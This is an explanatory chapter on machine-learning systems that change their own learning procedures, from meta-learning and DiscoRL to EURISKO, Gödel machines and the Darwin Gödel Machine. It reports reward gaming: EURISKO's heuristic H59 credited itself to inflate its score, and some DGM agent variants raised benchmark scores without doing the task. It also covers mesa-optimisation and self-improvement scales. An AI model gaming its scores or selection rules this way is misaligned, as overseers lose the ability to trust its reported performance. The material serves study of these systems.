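Two experiments from November 2026 are the reverse of these cases. Only parameters changed, but no fixed update rule changed them.

Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published the earlier one as a blog post on 2 November. IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report, describes the set-up. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, access to the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, an Alibaba model with about 800 million parameters. The small model tended to repeat itself until it reached its limit of 32,768 tokens, and 85 of the 96 answers in a first batch hit that limit. Astra could read and change the weights through Python and run the small model up to 50 times on practice problems, but it did not use gradient descent.

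Astra traced the repetition to layers 15 and 19. Each layer of a transformer adds to a running list of numbers called the hidden state, and these two layers were adding a pattern, or *direction*, that kept the model repeating itself. To weaken it, Astra changed 64 columns of one matrix in each layer, according to *Scalpel and Brush* (2026), a follow-up study of a similar agent. That makes 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the limit fell from 93% to 33.1%. The score on an instruction-following test rose from 21.0% to 62.3%.

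Astra does not appear to have taught the small model mathematics. When the researchers tried the same thing on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely gets stuck in loops, the best result was a rise from 6.8% to 7.7%. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), another follow-up, reports the MIT group's view that such edits uncover skills rather than add them. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who was not involved, told Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* that Astra could probably do this only because it had trained on earlier experiments in which people made such edits.

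In the MIT experiment, a large model edited a small one. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a preprint from the University of Illinois and five other universities, Fan, He and colleagues had a model edit itself. The preprint opens with Turing's 1947 remark that letting a machine alter its own instructions provides the mechanism for learning from experience. The remark continues, "but this of course does not get us very far," as quoted in the Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026).

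The model was Qwen3.5 27B. In each session it received its own weights, its graded answers to practice maths problems and a Python workspace that blocked gradients and optimisers. It could run code up to 200 times and run itself up to 20 times, either to look at its hidden states or to compare its answers with and without an edit. Most of its failures were unfinished answers. In the session that produced the first successful edit, 80.5% of its answers hit the short limit of 4,096 tokens, while 96% of the answers it finished were correct.

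In that session the model took the average hidden state at layer 8 for 20 answers that finished and for 20 that didn't. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gave a direction *u*. It then changed each of the two matrices *W* through which layer 8 writes to the hidden state:

new *W* = *W* − 0.05 × *uuᵀW*

This removes 5% of the matrix's output along *u* and leaves the rest unchanged. If the layer would have added 2.0 in that direction, it now adds 1.9. The model had already tried similar edits in later layers and dropped them after they did badly in its tests. In one test, an edit corrected one answer but made six others wrong.

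On 490 problems that hadn't appeared in any session, with eight answers to each, this edit raised accuracy slightly, from 57.2% to 58.3% (p = 0.038). As a safeguard, Fan and colleagues then had their software test each finished edit once on reserved problems that the model couldn't read, and the model decided whether to submit or withdraw the edit. In the first eight sessions with this safeguard, the model withdrew five edits and submitted three. The best raised accuracy by 6.6 points, to 63.8%, and another raised it by 4.0 points. The Rio Times gives the remaining gain as 0.5 points, which was not significant. The best edit simply added 0.5 to one kind of bias in every layer of a certain type.

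Fan and colleagues emphasise that each submitted edit was better than the one before, so the accuracy of the model in use rose each time. But every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. If the sessions were independent, three unequal gains would come out in rising order by chance one time in six.

The same model also repaired a damaged copy of itself. The researchers overwrote eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with noise 200 times as large as the normal spread of its weights, which reduced the copy's accuracy to zero. They told the model only that some values were corrupt. The model compared the largest weight in each matrix with the median weight and found one matrix where the ratio was 1,397, while no other exceeded about 162. It then clipped the extreme values in that matrix and 19 others. Accuracy recovered to 33.0%, against 58.5% for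 the undamaged model. Clipping only the matrix it had identified would have restored accuracy to 55.0%, so clipping the other 19 made the result worse. The repair also worked on image problems, where the copy regained 83% of the undamaged model's accuracy.

The fault was conspicuous, and the undamaged model diagnosed it, so this is closer to a model repairing a copy of itself than to a damaged model repairing itself. There is also little evidence that the ability appears only in larger models. The 2-billion-parameter version made no edit, and the 4- and 9-billion versions broke themselves by adding random noise, but that comparison covers one family of models and very few sessions. The Rio Times, whose automated newsroom produced its article, had found no independent replication by 26 November.

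### Where direct weight editing belongs

Both experiments look like ordinary learning when judged by which parts can change. Fan and colleagues only allow edits that replace a block of weights with another of the same shape, so the architecture stays fixed, nothing changes on the five axes, and gradient descent could in principle have reached the edited model.

A fixed gradient formula determines each update to the film-rating predictor, so an engineer who knows the formula and the next rating can calculate the update. Qwen writes a new update formula each time and then discards it, so nobody could have calculated from the practice problems that it would subtract 5% of a direction in layer 8 in one session and add 0.5 to a set of biases in another. The researchers set the criterion for an edit, which was to reduce unfinished answers without lowering accuracy, and the model judged whether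 an edit met it.

When a model edits itself, the learning procedure includes the model that reads the data and writes the edit, so its weights are both parameters and part of the learning procedure. In the experiment this made no difference, because the original model did the editing in every session. But Fan and colleagues suggest that an edited model could run the next session. If it did, and its edits also affected how well it edits, then changing the parameters would change the learning procedure, and the distinction between the two would no longer apply to that system.

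In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a language model write its own training examples and instructions for the update, then used ordinary fine-tuning to change its weights. Gradient descent still adjusts the parameters, but the model now determines the training data and some of the settings, both of which are part of the learning procedure.

| System | Which parts can change | What makes the change | Who set the selection rule |
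|---|---|---|---|
| Step size halves on a timetable | Parameters, step size | Fixed formulas | No selection |
| Step size halves when progress stalls | Parameters, step size | Fixed formulas | The programmer |
| Adam | Parameters, running averages | A fixed formula | No selection |
| Samuel's checkers program | Coefficients, choice of features | Two layers of written rules | Samuel |
| Qwen3.5 27B editing itself | Parameters | Code that the model writes afresh | Researchers set the aim; the model judges |

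### A scale of self-improvement

In September 2026, researchers in China posted a preprint on what it would take to build "the last AI built by humans", meaning one that could create its own successors. The preprint ranks AI systems from Level 1 to Level 5. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, people lead the development at the lower levels. At higher levels, systems increasingly identify their own weaknesses and decide how to address them, and eventually they improve the way they improve themselves.

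The scale measures how much of the work people have handed over, not how much of the learning procedure can change. Qwen3.5 27B found a weakness in itself and chose how to fix it, so it would presumably rank well above Samuel's program, in which a person had worked out nearly everything in advance. But Samuel's program changed its own architecture, whereas Qwen changed only parameters. A single scale has to rank one above the other. Answering the three questions separately can show both that Qwen's changes were harder to predict and that Samuel's program could change more parts.

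Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that self-improving systems have existed for decades, and gave evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning as examples. Such systems do improve their performance, but a system can do that for years under a learning procedure that never changes, as the reinforcement-learning version of GenPage would. A-Evolve-Training, which Live Science also describes, comes closer to the top of the scale. Over four rounds, it tried different training techniques on a language model with 30 billion parameters and used the results to change how it ran later experiments, with modest gains.

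Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, pointed out that the preprint describes a gradual handover of responsibility, so there may never be an obvious "last" model built by people. The handover doesn't have to follow the order of the levels. A company could let a program choose its step sizes, then its architectures, and still write every selection rule itself.

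## Learning an update rule while the outer search stays fixed

Most systems that change their own learning procedure can change only part of it. People write a search program, specify which part it may change and how to score each change, and keep the search itself fixed. When such a search learns part of a learning procedure from data, researchers call it *meta-learning*.

### Two loops

The search consists of two loops. The *inner loop* is ordinary training, which looks for the best parameters θ under a given learning procedure P. The *outer loop* looks for the procedure whose trained model scores best:

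inner loop: θ(P) = the parameters with the lowest training loss under P

outer loop: best P = the procedure whose θ(P) has the lowest validation loss

Validation loss is the error on data that the inner loop has not trained on. The penalty λ in the film-rating predictor shows why the outer loop needs it. If ordinary training adjusted λ along with the vectors, it would set λ to zero, because any positive penalty adds to the sum that training minimizes. An outer loop that minimized only the error on the training ratings would also tend to set λ to zero, even though a penalty of 0.015 gave better predictions of unseen ratings in Green's tests.

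Held-out data also become less reliable as the outer loop reuses them to compare procedures. Suppose the loop tries 100 equally good procedures, and chance shifts each measured error with a standard deviation of 0.001. The procedure with the lowest measured error will look about 0.0025 better than it is. Careful researchers therefore keep a further set of data that neither loop has used.

### A step size that training adjusts

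The step size is an obvious thing to learn, since a textbook account quoted in *Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent* (Baydin, Martínez Rubio and colleagues, 2017) calls it "often the single most important hyper-parameter". Baydin and colleagues adjust it by gradient descent, just like a parameter, using a hypergradient, which is a slope with respect to a hyperparameter. Almeida and colleagues had already published the idea in 1998, but few people noticed their paper.

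Suppose the objective is to make ½*w*² as small as possible, starting from *w* = 1. The slope of ½*w*² is *w*, so with a step size of 0.1 the first update gives

*w* = 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9

For any step size α, the loss after that update would have been ½(1 − α)². Its derivative with respect to α is −(1 − α), or −0.9 at α = 0.1. The minus sign means that a larger step would have given a lower loss. With an outer step of 0.5, the step size becomes

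α = 0.1 − 0.5 × (−0.9) = 0.55

and the next update gives

*w* = 0.9 − 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.405

If the step size had stayed at 0.1, *w* would have been 0.81.

The −0.9 is minus the product of the last two slopes, 0.9 and 1. The program has already calculated both, so it doesn't have to repeat the first update. If two slopes in a row have the same sign, *w* is still heading for the bottom and the steps can be longer. If the signs differ, the last step went past the bottom and the steps should be shorter.

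The outer step of 0.5 was still set by hand. With an outer step of 5, the step size would have jumped to 4.6 and *w* to −3.24, further from zero than its starting value. In one set of experiments, Baydin and colleagues used an outer step of 0.0001. They also took the shortcut of calculating the hypergradient from the training loss instead of the validation loss.

Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Descent*, let a second optimiser adjust the outer step, a third adjust the second, and so on. Someone still has to choose the top optimiser's setting, but they found that this choice matters less as more levels are added. In one test, plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 reached 77.5% accuracy, and adding one level of tuning raised this to 88.4%. Training again with the step size fixed at 0.145, the value the tuning had ended on, gave 88.8%, so in this case the gain came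 from finding a good step size rather than from changing it during training.

Automatic tuning can also push a setting outside its valid range. Two of Adam's settings must lie between 0 and 1, but the hypergradient doesn't keep them there, so Chandra and colleagues had to add the limits themselves.

### Wider searches

Many settings can't be adjusted by following a slope because they can't change by small amounts. A customer vector, for example, can have 20 or 21 entries, but not 20.3. Hyperparameter search instead trains a separate model for each candidate. Grid search tries every combination of the listed values, so five settings with ten values each take 100,000 training runs. Random search tries a sample of the combinations, while Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to choose what to try next. Population-based training trains many models at once and periodically copies the settings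 of the better ones.

Architecture search covers whole network designs, not just settings. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Zoph and Le had one neural network write descriptions of others. They trained each network it described and used that network's validation accuracy as the reward for the one that wrote the description. According to Woodside's *Examples of AI Improving AI* (2023), researchers had shown by April 2023 that GPT-4, which can suggest designs outside a predefined list, could also do architecture search.

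A *learned optimiser* replaces a hand-designed update rule with a trained one. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, used a small recurrent network as the optimiser, which keeps a memory from one step to the next. For each parameter of the model in training, the network takes in the slope of the loss and outputs the change to make. The outer loop adjusts the optimiser's weights so that the models trained with it reach a lower loss. These optimisers beat standard hand-designed ones on the kinds of task they had trained for, and worked on new tasks with a similar structure. But the learned update rule is a set of network weights, which are much harder to read than a formula.

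An outer loop can also search for an update rule written as a program. In 2020 Real and colleagues at Google published AutoML-Zero, which started from empty programs with three parts, for setting up the model, predicting and learning. An evolutionary search added, removed and altered lines of basic mathematics, and kept the programs that predicted best. It rediscovered small neural networks that learn by gradient descent.

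Chen and colleagues, also at Google, searched for update rules alone and in 2023 published one called Lion. For each parameter it keeps a running average *m* of recent slopes. Leaving out a penalty on large weights, its usual form is

*c* = 0.9 × *m* + 0.1 × slope

new parameter = old parameter − γ × sign(*c*)

new *m* = 0.99 × *m* + 0.01 × slope

The sign is +1 or −1, so every parameter moves by exactly γ unless *c* is zero. Lion uses less memory than Adam because it keeps one running average per parameter instead of two. A program found this rule, but an engineer can work out its next update by hand, as with the film-rating predictor. So a search with few restrictions can still produce a rule that is easy to inspect, if it searches for short programs and someone simplifies the result.

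### What DiscoRL learns

DiscoRL, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025, is probably the strongest example of a learned rule for reinforcement learning. A reinforcement-learning agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and learns from the rewards it gets. It usually learns to predict something as well, because rewards may arrive long after the actions that earned them. DQN, a hand-designed method, predicts how much reward is still to come after each possible action. It moves each prediction towards the reward the agent just received plus its prediction for the next situation.

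People decided what DQN should predict and how it should learn from the prediction. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) used an outer loop to discover both. The outer loop trained the rule only on toy environments, but agents using the rule could still learn to play Atari games to some extent. DiscoRL follows the same idea with many more environments, all of them much more complex.

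The learned part of DiscoRL is a *meta-network*. The released version, Disco103, has 754,778 parameters, according to *disco-103*, Asystemoffields' conversion of the released weights to another software library. The meta-network takes in a stretch of an agent's experience, including its actions, its rewards, the probability it gave to each action, and its predictions. It outputs targets, which are the action probabilities and predictions that the agent should have produced instead. Gradient descent then moves the agent's outputs towards those targets.

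Suppose an agent gives "left" and "right" a probability of 50% each, and the meta-network's targets are 70% and 30%. The usual loss for matching probabilities pushes the logit for "left" up in proportion to 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and pushes the logit for "right" down equally. A hand-written optimiser turns these pushes into changes to the agent's parameters. DiscoRL has therefore learned what agents should aim for after each experience, but people wrote the formula for the step towards that aim.

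Some of the agent's predictions have no predefined meaning. The agent outputs a list of numbers, and the meta-network provides targets for them. The project's web page, *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), reports that after training these numbers predicted large upcoming rewards and how undecided the agent would soon be between actions. Researchers had to discover this afterwards, just as people had to work out what the film vectors meant.

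### How the outer loop trained it

The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first targets are useless. A large population of agents, each in its own environment, learns from the same meta-network. The outer loop estimates how well the agents are doing, then works backwards through their updates to calculate how changing each of the meta-network's weights would have affected their performance. This is the same kind of calculation that gave −0.9 for the step size, but it covers about 750,000 weights at once and goes through a chain of updates.

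Storing or recomputing the intermediate values of all those updates takes a lot of memory or computation. Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) developed one of the techniques that made the calculation practical, in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*. Even so, learning Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processor cores, according to *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), an independent experiment with the same method. DiscoRL replaced each agent with a new one after 20 million to 200 million steps, so the rule had to work for new agents as well as experienced ones.

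People set everything else, including the environments, the measure of performance, the agents' designs and the formula for changing the meta-network. DiscoRL could not replace reward as the agents' objective.

### Results and transfer

Oh and colleagues first trained a rule called Disco57 on 57 Atari games, then used it unchanged to train new agents on two other sets of environments, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They produced a second rule, Disco103, by adding those environments to the outer loop's training. They tested both rules on three games not used to train either one: Crafter (a survival game), NetHack (a dungeon game) and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes). The agents in these tests learned each game from scratch, so only the learning rule transferred from earlier training.

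The researchers report that DiscoRL outperformed the best existing methods or was competitive with them on several benchmarks. It also worked with agents much larger than those used in its training, and with very different observations and sets of actions. This is easier because the rule works from the agent's actions, rewards and outputs, and never receives the screen image. The rule improved as the researchers added more environments of greater variety and difficulty.

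Small independent tests have had more mixed results. Gaspard trained agents on six tasks and compared Disco103 with DQN. Disco103 had the higher average score on two Atari games, *Qbert* (874 against 409) and *Seaquest* (441 against 389). DQN scored higher on the other four tasks, including *Breakout* (9.2 against 1.6). But Gaspard used small networks and 4 million steps of training, while the published Atari tests used 200 million. The agents also received the contents of the console's memory instead of the picture. These scores don't contradict the published ones, but they suggest that a rule that performs better with large agents and long training may perform worse than a simple one when agents are small and training is short.

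In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) reversed the controls partway through a simple ball-catching game, and agents using Disco103 seemed to recover better than agents using DQN. But the comparison depended on how much past experience each agent could store for training, which is not part of the update rule. The storage capacities initially differed, and when Luo made them equal, DQN came out slightly ahead.

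Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested Disco103 on cooperative tasks, though its environments had not taught cooperation. In a short navigation experiment, two agents learned together and the team's score rose by 1.07. When the researchers paired the trained Disco103 agent with the untrained version of its partner, the score was 0.12 lower than at the start, so the partner had evidently compensated for the Disco103 agent. With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook a standard hand-designed method, even with unfamiliar partners.

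Gaspard also used the method to train a new rule on 16 games whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks. Agents trained with the rule did better than agents trained with its untrained version on all 26 test games, but worse than DQN on all six that people had designed. Its training used only about 225 million steps of experience, compared with roughly 34 billion for Disco57, so the experiment can't show whether the random games or the short training limited its performance.

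### After the outer loop stops

The Disco103 update rule no longer changes. While the outer loop was running, the whole system was rewriting its learning procedure. An agent that trains with the finished rule is an ordinary learner, even though no person wrote the rule. An engineer who wants to know what a system may do later needs to ask both where its update rule came from and whether the rule is still changing.

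A finished rule can still have a memory, as Disco103 does, which it carries from each update to the next much as Adam carries its running averages. In the ball-catching game, Luo found that agents learned well whether rewards were a thousandth or a thousand times their normal size. When Luo erased the memory after every update, the agents still coped with the large rewards but not with the small ones. A rule with frozen weights can therefore respond differently to the same experience at different times.

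### Learning methods inside a trained network

Ordinary training can produce a learned learning method without anyone building an outer loop. For example, if a prompt gives a language model a few words with their translations into an invented language, the model may continue the pattern correctly. This is in-context learning, and GenPage's response to a member's latest actions is another example of it.

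A small example shows how a network could do this by something like gradient descent. Suppose the prompt contains two pairs of numbers, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and asks what goes with 3. One way to answer is to assume that *y* = *wx*, start from *w* = 0 and take one gradient step on half the squared error. With a step size of 0.2, this gives

*w* = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2

so the answer is 2 × 3 = 6.

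Attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input, can get the same answer without ever calculating *w*. In its simplest, linear form, it compares the query with each example by multiplying them, then uses the results to weight the examples' answers:

0.2 × [(1 × 3) × 2 + (2 × 3) × 4] = 0.2 × (6 + 24) = 6

The two calculations are the same sum in a different order. The 0.2 is part of the network's trained parameters, which stay fixed, and the information about this particular pattern exists only while the network processes the prompt.

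This shows that attention can carry out a gradient step, but not that training would find the necessary parameters. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) gives strong evidence that training does find them, at least for transformers made only of attention layers and trained on simple regression tasks, where the answer is a number. Deeper networks learned a faster variant of gradient descent.

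*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers actually learn a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its gradient. In the example above, the step size of 0.2 happened to be exactly right. A second-order method would calculate the step size from the examples, here as 1/(1² + 2²), so it would also get the right answer from other pairs. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes another method related to gradient descent for transformers that classify examples and use the softmax attention found in most language models.

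All these networks were trained on small mathematical tasks, and what large language models do is much less clear. In 2022 Dai and colleagues compared in-context learning in GPT models with fine-tuning on the same examples. They found that the two had similar effects inside the network and concluded that the models implicitly perform gradient descent. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) found that untrained models, which can't learn in context, got comparable similarity scores. This badly weakens the comparison as evidence of gradient descent.

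*Do Pretrained Transformers Really Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), by Shen and colleagues, reports that changing the order of the examples in a prompt affects a language model differently than it affects gradient descent. A single gradient step on all the examples together gives the same result in any order. There is good evidence that training can produce a method like gradient descent inside a small transformer, but nobody has shown that large language models generally learn from their prompts this way.

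### Mesa-optimisation

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) introduced the term *mesa-optimiser* for a trained network that itself runs an optimisation algorithm. The algorithm that trains the network is the *base optimiser*. Most trained networks are not mesa-optimisers. For example, training optimises an image classifier's parameters for low error, but the classifier generally doesn't search for anything when it classifies a picture.

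The network's objective may differ from the one it was trained under. People choose the base optimiser's objective and can read it in the code, but a mesa-optimiser's objective is somewhere in its parameters. Training only favours networks that behave well on the training data, and two different objectives can produce the same behaviour there but different behaviour on other data. The paper calls the problem of making the mesa-optimiser's objective match the base optimiser's *inner alignment*.

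In-context learning alone doesn't show that a network is a mesa-optimiser, since the network might continue a pattern by copying from similar examples. The small transformers trained on regression are closer to being mesa-optimisers, because each layer can reduce an error on the examples in the prompt. But training reduced much the same kind of error, so these transformers show little sign of the mismatch between learned and training objectives that worries people.

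### Adaptation within a session

In a recommender such as GenPage, daily training also changes how the model responds to what a member did a minute ago, even if engineers leave the update rule, the objective and the architecture unchanged.

GenPage's fixed architecture and the engineers' formula determine its reachable set, even if we treat its response to a session as the learning procedure and daily training as the outer loop that improves it.

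The choice of description affects how to stop such a recommender from adapting. Freezing its parameters ends the daily changes, but it would still adapt to each member during a session unless engineers also removed recent actions from the input. With the parameters frozen, they can study this adaptation by running the same staged session several times with one action changed and comparing the resulting pages.

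## Systems that can edit the procedure that edits them

DiscoRL learned an update rule, but that rule could not change the outer loop that searched for it. Adding another loop on top, as Chandra and colleagues did with their stacked optimisers, leaves the new top loop fixed. A *self-referential* system avoids the endless stack because the part that does the editing can also edit itself.

In the earlier notation, a process R computes a new learning procedure P from the results. In a self-referential system, R also computes a new version of itself:

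(new P, new R) = R(P, R, results)

After a system edits its editing procedure, it must use the new version to make the next change. A program that overwrites the file containing its editor but keeps running the old copy doesn't qualify.

R usually both proposes changes and decides which ones to keep. Researchers often let a system edit how it proposes changes but not the selection rule.

### EURISKO

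Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built the best-known early example. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program that searched for new concepts and for new heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding and improving concepts. Lenat's previous program, AM, explored mathematics with heuristics he had written, but stalled because it couldn't find new ones for the fields it opened up. EURISKO stored each heuristic in the same format as everything else it worked on, as a record with separate slots for its conditions, actions and "Worth", a score from 0 to 1000. A heuristic could therefore operate on spaceship designs, on other heuristics or on itself.

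Lenat describes one such cycle. A heuristic called H12 had been useful many times, and another heuristic was to generalise anything with such a record. EURISKO copied H12 and changed an AND in the copy's conditions to an OR. The copy's quick first test passed much more often than the original's, but the copy was relevant no more often. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One of them, a rule against replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, became permanent, so the failed edit changed how EURISKO made later edits.

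EURISKO's most famous success was in a war game called Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which players design fleets of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. EURISKO simulated battles and revised its designs and heuristics after each one. The journalist George Johnson describes how the Worth of energy guns fell from 500 to 100 after the program found that ships could carry enough armour to stop them. EURISKO's fleet won the 1981 national tournament. The organisers then changed the rules, and a new EURISKO fleet won in 1982.

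Every record also had a slot for its creator. Johnson writes that these slots all contained Lenat's name at first, and that newer records increasingly named heuristics instead. This kind of record-keeping led to EURISKO's best-known failure. Lenat noticed that a new heuristic, H59, had quickly reached a Worth of 999, and he couldn't see why. H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared.

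H59 could change the records that went into the formula for Worth, so it didn't need to change the formula itself. Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent, since the heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he might add. He finally put a small layer of code where the rest of the system couldn't modify it, giving up some self-reference to protect the selection rule. Another heuristic called for deleting every heuristic the program had written, but that heuristic happened to be one of the first EURISKO deleted.

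Lenat had also stored EURISKO's control loop in the editable format, hoping that the program would improve it. He reports that such changes "always resulted in bugs". Edits tended to work only where he had divided the code into small slots with known purposes, because a random change to a large program usually breaks it. EURISKO also found operations on Lisp's basic data that could destroy the environment it was running in. These were hard to prevent, even though the Lisp system was supposed to be a fixed foundation. Most of the evidence about EURISKO is Lenat's own account, since he kept the source code private during his lifetime.

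### The Gödel machine

EURISKO kept changes that seemed to work. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist in Switzerland, proposed a machine that would change itself only after proving that the change was worthwhile. *Gödel Machines* names it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves. *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007) and Schmidhuber's other papers describe its parts:

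- a problem solver, which can be quite poor at first
- a utility function that the user chooses, such as expected total future reward
- axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own software and whatever people know about its environment
- a proof searcher, which systematically tries out pairs of programs and proofs

Each program in a pair would rewrite part of the machine. The machine runs it as soon as the accompanying proof establishes that

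expected utility of switching now > expected utility of continuing to search

The expected utility of continuing to search accounts for every better rewrite that the machine might find later. Suppose its present software has an expected utility of 100, and a candidate rewrite would raise this to 110. If the axioms imply that further searching would lead to a rewrite worth 130, but that the lost time would reduce utility by 5, then continuing is worth 125 and the machine doesn't switch. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine does make is globally optimal, so it can't get stuck with a small improvement that blocks a larger one. This guarantee depends on the axioms. If they describe the environment wrongly, the machine can prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

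All of the machine's software is editable, including the proof searcher, but its hardware is fixed. A rewrite could even delete the searcher, for instance if the problem solver could make better use of the searcher's computing time. But the machine evaluates each proposal using its existing utility function and axioms, so the first rewrite must meet criteria the user originally chose.

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. One obstacle is that useful axioms about the real world are rarely available. Suppose the film-rating predictor could lengthen its vectors from 50 entries to 51. To prove that this would reduce its error on future ratings, it would need axioms about how half a million people will react to films they haven't seen. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that such proofs are impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions. Their example is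 a new testing tool for a coding agent, which may help one agent and hinder another, depending on how each agent's language model was trained.

Time is another obstacle, besides the logical limits on what a system can prove about itself. Schmidhuber's claim of optimal speed concerns how search time grows with problem size, and allows a constant factor that could be enormous. The machine can reduce this factor by rewriting its own searcher, but only after the slow searcher has proved that the rewrite is useful.

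*Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), also by Schmidhuber, argues that if no provably useful rewrite exists, humans won't find one either. That is true of provable improvements, but engineers seldom look for those. Netflix, for example, changes its recommender after an A/B test, which provides evidence rather than proof. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) dates the first feasible implementation to the arrival of powerful language-model agents. The systems it then discusses also test their changes rather than prove them useful, so they are not Gödel machines in the original sense.

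### A weight matrix that changes itself

Ten years before the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber worked on a much simpler self-referential system, a neural network that changes its own weights while it runs. Irie, Schlag and colleagues built an updated version in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (2022).

An ordinary network layer multiplies its input *x* by a matrix of weights *W* to get an output *y*. The self-referential matrix produces three more things from the same multiplication: a key *k*, a query *q* and a learning rate β. Leaving out a function that rescales the vectors, the calculation is

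*y*, *k*, *q*, β = *Wx*

new *W* = *W* + σ(β) × (*Wq* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ

The function σ keeps the learning rate between 0 and 1. *Wk* is the matrix's current response to the key, and *Wq* is its response to the query. The update moves the response to the key towards the response to the query.

Suppose one row of *W* is (1.0, 0.5), the key is (0.8, 0.2), the query is (0.2, 0.8) and σ(β) is 0.5. The row's response to the key is 0.9 and its response to the query is 0.6, so the row becomes

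(1.0, 0.5) + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.9) × (0.8, 0.2) = (0.88, 0.47)

Its response to the key falls from 0.9 to about 0.80. Every row changes this way, including the rows that compute the next key, query and learning rate, so each update also changes how the matrix computes the next update.

The film-rating predictor's update also multiplies an error by a vector, but its error is the distance from a real rating, and its step size is fixed. The self-referential matrix receives any correct answers as part of its input. It calculates both the target and the step size from its own weights, so the same numbers serve as its parameters and as most of its learning procedure.

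The two formulas and the size of the matrix never change. An ordinary outer loop trains the starting values of *W* by gradient descent. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023), a later study, describes these values as encoding the "seed self-modification algorithm". After that training, the matrix continues to change itself, but no selection rule compares the new matrix with the old one and keeps the better of the two.

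Irie and colleagues compared it with DeltaNet, in which a separate network with fixed weights writes the changes. Both had to learn to recognise five kinds of image from a few labelled examples. On photographs, both reached 47.0% accuracy with one example of each kind, and DeltaNet did slightly better with five (62.7% against 61.4%).

The researchers then used sequences that switched partway from handwritten characters to photographs. After the switch, the self-referential matrix averaged 53.3% accuracy and DeltaNet 50.4%. Both were close to the 20% expected by chance on the first photograph of each kind, but by the tenth they reached 58.0% and 54.8%. The difference is modest, but it appears where the self-referential matrix's ability to change how it updates itself should help most, since DeltaNet has to write its changes in the same way before and after the switch.

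### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. Their Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and a Python program that gives the model its instructions and tools. It has one tool for running commands and one for editing files. The DGM can rewrite the Python program but not the language model, whose parameters stay frozen. Each round has five steps:

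1. **Choose a parent.** The DGM picks an agent from its archive at random. High-scoring agents and agents with few offspring have a better chance, but every agent has some.
2. **Propose a change.** A language model reads the logs of the parent's attempts at benchmark tasks and describes one feature to add.
3. **Edit.** The parent receives this description as a programming task and carries it out on its own code, which produces a new agent.
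4. **Test.** The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks, and goes on to more if it does well enough.
5. **Archive.** The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

An agent can join the archive even if it scores lower than its parent, because some changes help only in combination with later ones. A system that kept only the best agent so far would discard those changes.

After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had added better editing tools, ways to handle long inputs and a step for reviewing proposed solutions. The researchers point out that language models have probably seen SWE-bench in training but are less likely to have seen Polyglot. Some variants raised their score without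 doing the task.

The DGM also did better than a version without an archive, in which each agent built on the latest one, and a version in which the original agent made every edit. The second comparison matters more here because both systems could improve their coding agents, but only the DGM could use the improved agents to make later edits.

The agent's code carries out the edits in step 3 and can itself be edited. The archive, the choice of parent and the benchmark are fixed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues envisage agents that rewrite the scripts for training their own language model, but left this out because it would take too much computation.

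Other groups have changed different parts of this design. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a problem, and Gödel Agent changes its own code as it runs.

### Hyperagents

The DGM relies on its benchmark and its self-editing both being coding tasks, so an agent that improves at one should improve at the other. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not have this advantage. The DGM is also limited by step 2, because people wrote the instructions for that step and the DGM can't change them.

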